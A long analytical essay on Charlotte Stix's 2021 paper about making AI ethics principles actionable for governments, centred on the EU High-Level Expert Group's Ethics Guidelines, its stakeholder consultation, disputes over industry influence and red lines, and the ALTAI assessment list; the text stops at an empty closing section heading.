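# Charlotte Stix's "Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy: Three Pathways" (2021)

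## What the paper asks and the expert group it studies

In *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021), Charlotte Stix proposes a procedure for writing ethical principles about artificial intelligence (AI) that governments can turn into policy. Her three pathways are to survey the technology, the public and the existing law before drafting, to draft with a broad mix of stakeholders while taking outside feedback, and to supply tools for putting the principles into practice. She draws them largely from one case, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which a group of independent experts wrote in 2018 and 2019 for the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU). The journal *Science and Engineering Ethics* received the paper on 6 June 2020, accepted it on 29 December 2020 and published it online on 19 February 2021.

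### Many principles, few policies

Stix uses the term "AI ethics principles" for any document that sets out policy, based on ethical considerations, for developing and deploying AI. Many such documents existed by 2020. In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compiled an inventory of documents from organizations as varied as Microsoft, the Finnish company Tieto, a government agency in Dubai and a coalition of radiology societies. They also recorded each document's intended audience. Tieto, for example, wrote its guidelines for itself, while Microsoft wrote its advice on chatbots for developers.

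Documents like those two were never meant to change government policy, and Stix does not fault them for failing to. She criticises the sizeable group that does address governments, including the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the principles that the US Defense Innovation Board wrote for the Department of Defense. She finds few clear shifts in government policy that can be traced to a particular set of principles. This is her judgement, which she supports by citing other critics, not by counting policies. The Department of Defense, however, did adopt the board's principles.

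Stix offers two explanations for the gap. The charitable one is that it was too early to tell, because making policy takes time and most of the documents were less than two years old when she wrote. The other is that principles in their current form had fallen short of their promise and had reached the limit of what they could do. She doesn't choose between these, and in 2020 she could hardly have done so, because it would take more time to see which was right. The answer matters for her proposal. If the principles had fallen short, a better drafting procedure would address the problem. If they only needed a few more years, the procedure might still speed things up, but the fault it is meant to fix may not have existed.

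Stix thinks principles are attractive because they condense difficult ethical questions into something that developers, users and officials can all read. Drafting them is difficult because it means fitting broad ethical theories into a short list and balancing the ideal outcome against one that a government could bring about. In her view, earlier work had mostly dealt with the ideals, so she focuses on the practical side. She accepts that a workable outcome may look second-best from a strict ethical standpoint, but argues that it will often be what gets principles into policy at all.

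### What counts as being actioned

"Actionable" is the paper's central term, and Stix explains it through examples. Policymakers act on principles most directly when a policy document contains wording that reflects a specific section of them. They can also adopt measures that build on a recommendation, whether to enable something or prevent it. For example, a government might fund a kind of research, or restrict a use of AI, because the principles called for it.

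She then extends the idea beyond citation and regulation. Principles could shape funding decisions, taxation, public education or social security. Her examples include more money for socially relevant research, teaching programmes that make the public more alert to AI, and a rethinking of retirement systems as automation spreads. Principles may also affect professional codes of conduct, trade union demands or consumer behaviour. Stix welcomes these effects, though her subject is government. She adds that in a crisis or political upheaval, existing principles may be the only instrument officials can use quickly, even if they aren't the best one.

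Some of these kinds of uptake are easier to check than others. Anyone can compare the wording of a statute with a set of guidelines, but it is much harder to show that a finance ministry moved money because of an ethics document when many other pressures favored the same decision. Stix also sets no threshold for how much influence is enough. A passing reference in a strategy paper and a binding legal duty would both seem to qualify, so a claim that a set of principles "was actioned" can mean little or a great deal.

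Stix asks how people should draft AI principles, not what the principles should say. She treats the lack of uptake as one of several bottlenecks and does not claim to resolve the others. She also does not argue that new ethics principles are the best way to govern AI. A prominent alternative is to build on international human rights law, which already has legitimacy and broad agreement. Stix agrees that this could be valuable and presents her approach as a complement, without ranking the two. The approaches overlap because advocates of the human-rights approach also call for dialogue across sectors and with many stakeholders.

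### The expert group and its mandate

The case study centres on the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission before Stix did, describes its origins and work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In April 2018, the Commission published an AI strategy with three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. It set up the expert group that June. Several member states had already begun writing their own principles, and the Commission wanted one European framework so that organisations in the single market would not have to guess which rules of conduct to follow.

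The Commission asked the group for two documents. The Ethics Guidelines were to help AI practitioners, meaning those who develop, deploy or use AI systems other than as end users or consumers. The Policy Recommendations were to advise EU institutions and member states. Stix's choice of model is a little awkward, because she judges principles by their effect on government policy but picked the Ethics Guidelines, which the group wrote for practitioners, over the Policy Recommendations.

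Both documents were advisory, because a Commission expert group cannot make binding rules and its mandate explicitly specified non-binding guidelines. Smuha therefore thinks that critics who faulted the group for producing soft guidance were criticizing the wrong body. She also reports that the members wanted to avoid writing yet another list of principles that a company could endorse for publicity and then ignore.

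The Commission selected 52 experts through an open call. They came from 28 countries, and 44 per cent were women. They included ethicists, lawyers, computer scientists and engineers, as well as people from companies, trade unions, consumer organisations and other civil society bodies. Critics later disputed the balance between them. The group had to deliver a first draft by the end of 2018, six months after its first meeting, and a revised text three months later. Nine months is not unusual for a Commission expert group, but it was tight for 52 people who had to produce two reports. Smuha points to another group that had the same period but only nine members. The expert group met in person nine times before adopting the Guidelines, with a public consultation on the draft during that time, and published them on 8 April 2019.

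The rules of procedure called for adoption by consensus. Under the standard rules for such groups, members vote only if consensus proves impossible. According to Smuha, this meant that no single camp could impose its views on the rest. Any member could also refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead, but none did. Members agreed on the document as a whole, though according to a statement on its first page, they do not necessarily agree with every sentence in it.

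Members argued until the last hour of the last meeting over whether to list two long-term prospects as ethical risks: artificial general intelligence, meaning machines able to learn any intellectual task that a human can, and "artificial moral agents", meaning systems that make moral judgements by themselves and act on them. Smuha observes that members often did not split by stakeholder group on the most controversial points.

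The group continued after its first two reports. The European Commission extended its mandate by a year in 2019, and the mandate ended in July 2020, according to the Commission's page about the group.

### From four principles to a checklist

The Ethics Guidelines define trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness covers both technical reliability and the social setting in which people use a system. Smuha describes how the Guidelines move from the abstract to the concrete over three chapters.

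The opening chapter draws on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and on international human rights law, and derives four ethical principles from them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out what a system does and why). The next chapter turns the four principles into seven key requirements for AI systems. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a web page that accompanies the document, summarises them along these lines:

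1. Human agency and oversight: systems should help people make informed decisions and should remain under proper human oversight.
2. Technical robustness and safety: systems should be secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: organisations should protect personal data, look after the quality and integrity of data, and control who has access to it.
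4. Transparency: people should know that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do, and should get explanations suited to them.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities, and involve stakeholders throughout.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: systems should benefit everyone, including future generations, and should be environmentally sustainable.
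7. Accountability: someone should answer for a system and its results, auditors should be able to examine it, and people should have access to redress.

The last of the three chapters is an assessment list, a set of questions practitioners can ask themselves about each requirement. After a trial with outside organisations, the group replaced it in July 2020 with a revised version known as ALTAI.

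Human oversight shows how the levels connect. The top level is the principle of respect for human autonomy, which almost nobody would reject but which gives an engineer almost no guidance. One level down, it becomes the requirement of human agency and oversight, which Smuha breaks into three parts: fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. The Commission's summary then lists three ways to arrange the oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in each decision the system makes. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system as it runs and can step in. With a "human in command", a person oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when, or whether, to use it. These are specific options a developer can choose between, and a checklist can include questions about which one a system uses and who is responsible for it. Smuha similarly describes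 the group's task as working out what operational steps a developer should take to secure human autonomy.

Requirements can conflict, for example when a more accurate system is harder to explain. The final text added a section on such trade-offs to the December 2018 draft. The section advises practitioners that some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off, and that a system should not proceed in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

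This layered structure matters for Stix's argument because a legislator can borrow from more than one of its levels. Although "respect human autonomy" would make a poor legal duty, a regulator could at least begin to enforce a duty to provide for human oversight.

### Why this case, and Stix's part in it

Stix gives two reasons for choosing the Ethics Guidelines. The guidelines are based on the protection of fundamental rights, and they had arguably informed EU policy directly, which few other principles had done. As evidence, she cites their influence on the political programme of Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission president in 2019, and the Commission's use of the seven key requirements as a basis for the legal obligations outlined in its February 2020 White Paper.

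The Commission had already welcomed the Guidelines on the day they came out, when it adopted a formal Communication supporting the seven requirements and encouraging everyone concerned to apply them. Smuha notes that the Commission has around 700 active expert groups and that their reports rarely become the subject of a Communication, which needs the agreement of every department. She attributes the quick agreement partly to the group's mixed membership, which meant the text already reflected many of the viewpoints within the Commission. This fits Stix's view that broad participation makes principles easier to act on.

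Stix picked the case because it had succeeded, but a single successful case cannot show which of its features led to the success. The Commission itself had ordered the Guidelines as part of a strategy that already included a legal framework for AI, so they had a far better chance of reaching EU law than a document from a university or a charity, however carefully its drafters consulted. Stix does not compare the group with one that used similar methods but failed to influence policy, which would help most in separating the effect of the group's methods from that of the Commission's sponsorship.

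Stix, a doctoral researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, coordinated the expert group while writing the paper, so she helped run the process she describes. She had earlier worked in the European Commission's unit for robotics and AI, where she contributed to the EU's AI strategy, according to a biography published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. According to her World Economic Forum profile, she is now Head of AI Governance at Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities.

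In the published paper's conflict-of-interest statement, Stix discloses her role as coordinator, says she neither reveals nor uses confidential information, and identifies no conflict between the role and her research. Her statement in the preprint is slightly stronger: she says she uses no information obtained during that work. A reader can accept all this and still allow for some bias, since a coordinator has reason to think well of the process she coordinated. Stix reports the main criticisms of the Guidelines, including industry influence and missing "red lines", but takes no position on their merits as a whole. Smuha's account needs the same allowance for bias because she held the same post.

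## Assessing the landscape and consulting stakeholders

Stix calls her first pathway a landscape assessment, which is a survey done before drafting. She compares it to the impact assessment a government department carries out before introducing a regulation. The aim is to find blind spots and practical obstacles while the drafters can still address them.

### From a vague principle to a specific one

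In the technical part of the survey, drafters list capabilities and ask which economic, social and political factors will help an application spread, who is likely to get hold of it, and how soon. On the social side, they look at what the public and policymakers know, what worries them and how well they can take part in the debate. They also review existing legislation to see which issues it already covers.

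Stix's main example is the principle that "an AI should not unduly influence human agency". This is nearly useless as policy because it doesn't specify which systems it applies to or what counts as undue. Suppose the drafters look at synthetic media (images, audio and video generated by AI). In 2020 they might have found that no technical tool could catch all of it and that the public knew too little about it. They would also have found California's Bolstering Online Transparency (B.O.T.) Act of 2018, which requires online bots to identify themselves so that they don't mislead people. The act doesn't cover everything an AI system produces. For instance, it doesn't apply when a person posts a fake recording from their own account, because no bot is involved.

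Stix doesn't write the improved principle, but it could easily say that people who publish synthetic audio or video should label it, governments should fund research on detection, and schools should teach pupils what the technology can do. A ministry could act on any of these. The legal survey needs care, though, because the B.O.T. Act is narrower than Stix's summary suggests. It covers only bots used to deceive Californians in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

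The same survey would produce different results in late 2026. Legislators have closed part of the gap that Stix pointed to. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers of generative AI to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce and to offer a free detection tool, and the EU's AI Act also imposes labelling duties. The technical tools have improved, but taking a screenshot still strips out identifying data, and anyone who runs an open model can leave the marks out. The public is far more familiar with AI now that chatbots are an everyday product, though knowing that fakes exist doesn't help people much in spotting a particular one. Labels also do little about a chatbot that openly identifies itself as AI and still flatters or persuades its user over many months. Someone drafting the principle today would probably focus less on disclosure and more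 on persuasion.

### New York's task force

Stix cites New York City as evidence that the lack of an assessment does harm. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the city council's technology committee, introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. Officials objected that this was impractical and a security risk. A later draft would instead have required a public list of the systems. The council finally dropped all disclosure requirements and created a task force, giving it 18 months to recommend rules for "automated decision systems", meaning software that makes official decisions or helps people make them.

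According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a "shadow report" from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, task force members from outside government repeatedly asked which systems the city used. Many agencies resisted, or gave selective information about one system. In April 2019, almost eleven months after the mayor announced the task force, its chairs told the council that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems. They also admitted that the members had not agreed on what an automated decision system was and had not reviewed any of the city's. AI Now then compiled its own list from press reports and public documents.

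The official account is similar but milder. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) describes a legal definition so broad that it arguably covered a spreadsheet with a sum formula, and months of debate without agreement on an alternative. Members also disagreed about whether they needed to see real examples, though they eventually reviewed four, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. All 20 members and chairs were volunteers with other jobs. In WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019), one of them, AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker, said the report could have been written without a task force.

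Stix attributes the weak recommendations partly to a lack of resources for a landscape assessment, and cites the shadow report in support. The shadow report is poor evidence about the quality of the recommendations, because its contributors wrote it before the official report came out and did not formally review it. (Richardson did later call the official report "a disappointment", in PoliticsNY's *“Shadow Report” Clashes With City Algorithms Report* (2019).) The shadow report is much better evidence of how the process broke down, and the main problem there seems to have been a lack of authority. The outside members knew they needed a survey and kept asking for one, but they could not make the agencies cooperate. Richardson therefore recommends that such bodies have investigatory powers. Advice to survey the landscape is of little use to a group that cannot require agencies to answer its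 questions.

The landscape assessment is also the one part of Stix's procedure that she does not take from the expert group. She bases her participation pathway on the diversity and working methods built around repeated feedback that she identifies in her case study, and her implementation pathway on the toolboxes. The assessment appears only when she sets out the framework. She calls it necessary for actionability, yet she describes no such assessment behind the Ethics Guidelines, her best example of principles that governments acted on. Perhaps the Commission had done enough of the work in its 2018 AI strategy, or perhaps principles can succeed without an assessment. The New York example gives drafters a good reason to do one, but it does not show that one is necessary.

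### Consulting before, during and after drafting

Stix argues that the drafting group should be diverse and should give an outsized say to the people AI systems are most likely to harm. But she thinks no group, whatever its size, can have the knowledge of hundreds of outside stakeholders, and that a closed group is more prone to groupthink. So she also wants drafters to consult outsiders, and she distinguishes three points at which they can do so.

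Most groups that consult stakeholders do so before drafting. They invite presentations or written answers to a set of questions, as a House of Lords committee did for its 2018 report on AI. This lets them learn early what people are worried about and what difficulties they already face. But nobody knows yet what will turn out to be useful, so the drafters ask broad questions, the respondents send generic answers, and important details may be missing or buried. Small organisations can also waste scarce time on submissions that have no effect. Stix proposes doing the landscape assessment first, so that the drafters know what to ask.

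Consulting during drafting gives people a text to object to while the drafters can still change it. Stix says this is rare and mentions Australia's AI ethics framework and New Zealand's draft algorithm charter as exceptions. She lists no drawbacks, but respondents mostly react to the frame that the drafters chose, and the drafters still have to decide between contradictory comments.

After publication, a consultation can show why nobody is using the principles, or which assumptions are out of date. Stix would like drafters to use it to revise the document and keep it current. The risk is that policymakers act before the revision is finished. The Commission had already used the seven key requirements in its White Paper by the time the expert group published its revised assessment list in July 2020, following a pilot.

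The timing of a consultation also doesn't determine how much influence the people consulted have. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, examined 56 guidance documents and found that rebalancing decision power is one of the expected benefits of involving stakeholders. In practice, this often doesn't happen. They cite an earlier analysis of 80 research articles about software projects, most of which involved stakeholders without letting them influence the core objectives. They study the development of AI systems, but policy drafters can make the same mistake if they collect hundreds of comments without changing anything important in the policy.

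### What 500 comments changed

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence revised its guidelines after consulting stakeholders. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out on 18 December and was open for comment for six weeks. More than 500 commenters responded through the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the Commission had set up, and representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting in January. Along with the final text, the group released a summary of the main criticisms and how it had dealt with them.

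One criticism was that the draft confused law with ethics. It divided trustworthy AI into technical robustness and an "ethical purpose", which combined fundamental rights, existing regulation and ethical principles. Readers could conclude that obeying the law was another voluntary commitment, and some commenters suspected an attempt to avoid regulation. According to Smuha, the group set up a small legal task force to remove the confusion from the text. The final version separated law from ethics, so that trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust.

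Commenters also asked what to do when principles conflict. The draft had stated that there was "no set way to deal with such trade-offs" and suggested returning to the underlying rights and consulting an ethics expert. The final version has a section on these conflicts. The geographic focus also changed. The draft had promoted trustworthy AI "made in Europe", and commenters pointed out that people in Europe need the same protection from systems made elsewhere.

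On other matters, the consultation only confirmed that people disagreed. Some commenters found the draft too negative about AI and others too optimistic. They disagreed most sharply about long-term risks. The draft briefly discussed artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and artificial general intelligence that could improve itself without supervision. It described these as very distant and perhaps very improbable, but potentially very harmful. It also stated that the group's members could not agree about them and wanted input. The commenters split along the same lines, so the consultation did not resolve the members' disagreement.

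Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. The passage shrank to a footnote, which records that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. The threat to leave seems to have counted for more than the opinion the public had given on the question.

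### Industry influence and the missing red lines

The argument over the group's membership mattered more than the footnote. Of the 52 experts, 23 came from companies such as Google, Airbus and IBM. Klöver and Fanta count 26, half the group, when they include lobby associations. They count four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that the group was too dominated by industry. She pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, while no academic expert on data protection had a seat.

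Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, made the most specific accusation. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that are not identified as AI. Metzinger says that industry members then pressed to remove the term, and the final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". Pachl gave a similar account and named the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope as a driving force. The head of the association declined to comment.

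The December draft already listed these four topics as "critical concerns" and warned that the members had not agreed on how serious they were, so much of the softening had happened before the public saw anything. Metzinger's claim that the final document has no non-negotiable principles is also too strong, since the Guidelines treat human dignity as a right that nobody may trade away. But people can still argue about whether face recognition violates an absolute right to dignity. A ban on a named use is much easier for a legislator to copy, so by Stix's own criterion the loss of the red lines made the Guidelines less actionable. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, made a very similar point in June 2019 when it called for "actionable policy with red lines".

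Metzinger called the exercise "ethics washing", by which he means cultivating ethical debate to delay, prevent or replace regulation. In extracts from his newspaper article, reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the Guidelines a compromise that he is not proud of, though also the best in the world on the subject. Access Now and BEUC were milder, supporting the Guidelines as a first step, according to BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step*. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that Access Now takes funding from technology companies, and quotes Access Now analyst Daniel Leufer as saying that the organisation had nonetheless called out industry dominance in the group and pushed for red lines.

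There is some evidence of delay. The expert group broke off its discussion of possible laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the Guidelines on time, and Klöver and Fanta note that this suited the companies. But only seven months later, in its June 2019 Policy Recommendations, the group asked the EU to consider binding duties for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, including traceability and checks before deployment. This undercut any hope industry members had that the Guidelines would replace regulation.

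Smuha answers the charge of industry dominance by pointing to the consensus rule and the absence of dissenting opinions. This is a good reply to the claim that industry dictated the text, but it doesn't really answer Metzinger's complaint, which is about the content of the final text. Under a consensus rule, any determined group can block a passage, so a group that wants weaker commitments only has to block the stronger ones. The lack of dissents is also weak evidence, since Metzinger signed the document and then attacked it in the press. Smuha's claim that the members did not always divide by sector is better supported, since the threats to withdraw over long-term risks came from an ethicist and a philosopher.

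Stix accepts that the balance between industry and civil society could have been better. The Commission chose members through an open call, and she suggests that in future it should hand-pick missing organisations, such as the European Network Against Racism. She responds to the charge of ethics washing by saying that critics mostly mean companies that write principles to hold off regulation, whereas her subject is government policy. This doesn't answer the criticism of the Ethics Guidelines, which was that companies had shaped principles commissioned by a government body. Metzinger also accused politicians of using ethics as a substitute for rules.

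### A larger experiment: the Code of Practice

The EU tried a far more open process in 2024 and 2025 to write its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers of models such as those behind chatbots can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. Unlike the expert group's members, they did not have to reach a consensus, because independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. After a public consultation by the Commission, the chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. The final version followed in July 2025. This process is close to what Stix recommends, because it had several rounds of feedback during drafting, while the expert group had one during drafting and another after publication.

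Complaints about industry returned in a different form. Model developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that the Code was meant for them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, objected that this gave the companies privileged access. There is a reasonable case for the workshops, since a voluntary code that no developer could carry out would achieve nothing. But Stix's remedy of hand-picking the missing groups would not have helped, because civil society organisations were already taking part. They wanted as much time with the people writing the text as the developers had.

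## Defining terms and supplying tools for implementation

In her third pathway, Stix wants drafters to provide methods for carrying out each recommendation and to specify who should do so, because most AI ethics principles have no concrete plan for this. But a method doesn't help much if the people using it understand the recommendation differently. Stix warns that drafters can appear to agree because they use the same word, and that their disagreement then causes trouble when somebody has to implement the recommendation.

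### Words that hide disagreement

One of her examples is safety. She cites Fjeld and colleagues (2020), who found that over 81 per cent of the documents they analysed recommended safety and security in some form. People can agree that safety means an acceptably low risk of harm and still disagree about how low that risk has to be. Drawing on an argument by Green (2018), Stix suggests that an AI system would have to pass the median of everyone's individual thresholds before people perceived it as safe. But a system that only just passed would still look unsafe to about half the public.

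Fairness is harder still, because people disagree about both what to measure and how much is enough. Stix cites Xiang and Raji (2019), who found that technical researchers often use legal terms for fairness without knowing enough law to use them as lawyers do, and that lawyers have the same problem with technical terms.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A program that picks exactly the qualified applicants makes no mistakes about either group, so an engineer who defines fairness as equal error rates would approve it. An engineer who defines fairness as equal selection rates would reject it, because it picks 50 per cent of the men and only 30 per cent of the women. An EU lawyer would ask whether the employer's criteria put women at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the employer could justify them. All three would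 endorse the principle that AI should be fair, but each would write a different rule to implement it.

The expert group had this problem too. Smuha mentions that its computer scientists and ethicists meant different things by "bias", and that the members only gradually found a shared language.

Stix's remedy is continuous debate among stakeholders, including several public consultations. This would bring out disagreements earlier, but somebody would still have to choose a definition. Drafters could state which meaning they intend and attach a test to it. But they might then never finish, because groups that decide by consensus rely partly on vague wording to publish anything, and 52 people could easily fail to agree on a formula for fairness.

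### What "trustworthy AI" means

The expert group's own key phrase has a similar weakness. Stix (2022), in *Artificial intelligence by any other name*, accepts that the Ethics Guidelines define "trustworthy AI" clearly, through the three conditions and the seven key requirements. Her complaint is about the word "trustworthy", which she thinks conflates at least five meanings:

- people trust the technology to work properly and safely;
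- the technology deserves the trust of those who use or encounter it;
- those people see it as trustworthy;
- those people experience it as trustworthy;
- the technology deserves everyone's trust.

It's hard to say how seeing something as trustworthy differs from experiencing it that way. But the difference between being trusted and deserving trust is important, because a company can use good advertising to make people trust its product without making the product any safer.

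Stix also doubts that "trustworthy" suits a technology at all. Passengers rely on the tests an aircraft has passed and trust the people and institutions responsible for those tests, but they don't usually call the aircraft itself trustworthy. She worries that calling an AI system trustworthy draws attention away from the people responsible for testing it. Even members of the expert group have had trouble with the word. ALLAI, an organisation that three of them founded, called the term vague in a passage of the proposed AI Act about scoring people's "trustworthiness".

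The phrase also lost content as others reused it. The OECD's 2019 principles cover many, but not all, of the expert group's requirements. The G20 countries then referred to the OECD's principles in their own statement without defining the term. An executive order from the first Trump administration has "trustworthy artificial intelligence" in its title but never properly explains it. In a joint statement with the United States, even the EU cited the OECD's version instead of its own expert group's. Stix admits she can't be certain the Americans took the phrase from the EU.

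Stix's later view of "trustworthy AI" is awkward for her 2021 paper, which treats matching text in a policy document as one sign that a government has acted on principles. The term's spread could look like a success by that measure, but in 2022 she describes it as influence over the description and not the content, and warns that it may backfire.

### What the toolboxes contain

The Ethics Guidelines offer technical and non-technical methods, and Stix adds more of each. The technical ones deal with the system itself. Explanation methods help people understand why a system produced a result, so that they can challenge it. Developers can also protect personal data and check that their training data represent the people the system will affect. They can test the system with inputs unlike the training data, or use "red teams" who attack it or try to make it fail. Stix recommends repeating tests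 after deployment and keeping audit trails, records that let an outsider reconstruct what happened.

The non-technical methods apply to organisations and governments. In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation works out what harm a system could do, and to whom. Employers can hire more diverse teams and give staff a safe way to report concerns. Governments can set up certification schemes or fund research. For example, Stix suggests that a principle about protecting the environment could come with a recommendation to fund work on algorithms that need less computing power.

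Stix mostly lists these tools without showing how they would serve a particular requirement, such as technical robustness and safety in software that a hospital buys to look for tumours in scans.

| Tool | Who uses it | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team test | Specialists working for the developer | A list of the attacks they tried and which ones worked |
| Test on unfamiliar data | The developer, with scans from other hospitals | Accuracy figures for each hospital and type of scanner |
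| Audit trail | The developer and the hospital | Dated records of software versions, results and doctors' corrections |
| Repeat testing | The hospital | New figures to compare with those from before the purchase |
| Staff reporting channel | Radiologists and other staff | Reports of missed tumours and false alarms |
| Certification | An independent body | A certificate, or reasons for refusing one |

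This is a big improvement on a principle that requires only that AI be safe. The hospital can ask for the test results before it buys, and an inspector can ask for the records afterwards. But the tools don't set an acceptable error rate. If the tests show that the software misses 4 per cent of tumours, somebody with authority still has to decide whether that is acceptable, perhaps by comparing it with the radiologists' own miss rate. Stix's toolbox can better inform that decision, but it doesn't specify who should make it.

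### Piloting the assessment list

The expert group's main tool was its assessment list. The European Commission piloted the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019. According to Stix, the pilot collected feedback through 50 day-long interviews with selected companies, two surveys (one for technical and one for non-technical stakeholders) and a space on the European AI Alliance forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020).

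Stix presents the pilot as an example of agile working, in which the group stress-tested its recommendations in the real world and then improved them. In Smuha's less flattering account, the group had planned to try the list on a few use cases before releasing the final Guidelines, and mentioned this plan in the December 2018 draft, but then ran out of time. The members were sceptical about publishing the list by the deadline, so they proposed a pilot to the Commission, and this gave them more time.

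The two accounts are compatible, and the pilot was a sensible response to a bad deadline. But the group would have preferred to test first, and this matters to anyone copying Stix's procedure. Testing later also limited what the pilot could change, because it covered only the assessment list and the Commission had already endorsed the seven requirements behind it. If a company had found a requirement unworkable, the group could have reworded the questions about it, but reopening the requirement itself would have been much harder.

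The feedback improved the list. The website for the revised version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes a shorter set of questions that is worded more consistently and lets users skip those that don't apply. In response to people trying to use the text, the group also separated legal obligations from recommendations and used fewer adjectives that were open to interpretation. Both of these changes address the problem of ambiguous wording.

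The group published the result, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. Its intended users range from developers and data scientists to legal, management and procurement staff, according to *European Commission's High-Level Expert Group released their final Assessment List*. Its use is voluntary. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) notes that organisations could ignore any parts they chose, and that no certification scheme existed for companies to show they had followed the list. If a careful company and a careless one both said they had used ALTAI, a customer would therefore have had no easy way to tell them apart.

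### Whether such tools work

Self-assessment was the usual approach at the time. In *Putting AI ethics to work* (2021), Ayling and Chapman collected 169 documents on AI ethics from 2016 to 2020 and found only 39 that offered a practical tool. They compared these tools with older methods, such as environmental impact assessments and financial audits. Most of the tools were internal, meaning that only the organisation itself judged the outcome and the tool offered no process for outside transparency or participation. ALTAI also fits this description. By contrast, most countries have written rules for independent financial audits into law.

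The Ethics Guidelines say who should act, which is what Stix asks for. They give senior management, lawyers, developers, and procurement and personnel departments roles in assessing a system. But Ayling and Chapman also noticed that the list leaves out users and customers, whereas Stix wants the people most at risk from AI to have an outsized say.

Later reviews found other weaknesses. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that the support they provide doesn't match the work they require. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits* argues that most toolkits are based on a reductionist view of ethics, which limits how much change they can bring about. These reviews examine what toolkits contain, so they can't show what happens when people use them.

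In *Brokering Ethics* (2025), Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 people who had used the Data Ethics Canvas, a one-page sheet of questions from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. The users valued it for assessing projects, for teaching colleagues about data ethics and as a starting point for their organisations' own rules. It also helped people with different jobs discuss the same problem. However, the sheet gives little guidance, and users often faced obstacles inside their organisations, so whether the exercise led to anything depended largely on individuals.

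Seven of the interviewees worked for the institute that publishes the Canvas, and most of the others were enthusiasts for it, so their praise is weaker evidence than their complaints. The interviews also can't show whether the Canvas made any system less harmful. Worth and colleagues note that few tools of this kind have been evaluated, so Stix's claim that toolboxes help principles get implemented is plausible but largely untested.

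### Tools for developers and tools for legislators

A tool that worked perfectly for developers might still do little for Stix's main goal of changing government policy. She describes the third pathway as the direct move from principles into policymaking, but many of the tools she lists are for people who build AI systems. Developers want to know how to meet a requirement, while legislators have to decide which systems it should cover, who will check them and what happens to a company that fails. ALTAI was not designed to help with those decisions.

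Policymakers may not know that such documents exist, and a toolbox is no use to an official who has never heard of the principles it belongs to. Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*, interviewed 15 people in the United States before October 2023 and found that their knowledge of the main frameworks was limited. Nine named 21 specific documents or policy efforts between them, and one person accounted for ten of these. Four people mentioned the AI Act, which was still a proposal, and two mentioned the OECD's principles. Nobody named the Ethics Guidelines. The sample is small and American, and the question was about "ongoing" efforts, so a European document from 2019 was unlikely to come up.

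A developer's checklist can help a legislator indirectly. If companies can answer a question about their system during a pilot, a law can reasonably require them to, and if the question confuses them, the legislator knows to reword it. Smuha hoped the Commission would use the pilot this way, though in 2019 she couldn't say whether it would. The White Paper came out five months before the finished tool, ALTAI, which suggests that the tool was not essential, although by then the Commission had the original list and the pilot had closed.

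Canada's algorithmic impact assessment, which Stix mentions as an example, fits her argument better. It is also a questionnaire, but a government directive requires federal departments to complete it before deploying an automated decision system.

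## Checking whether the principles became law: the EU AI Act

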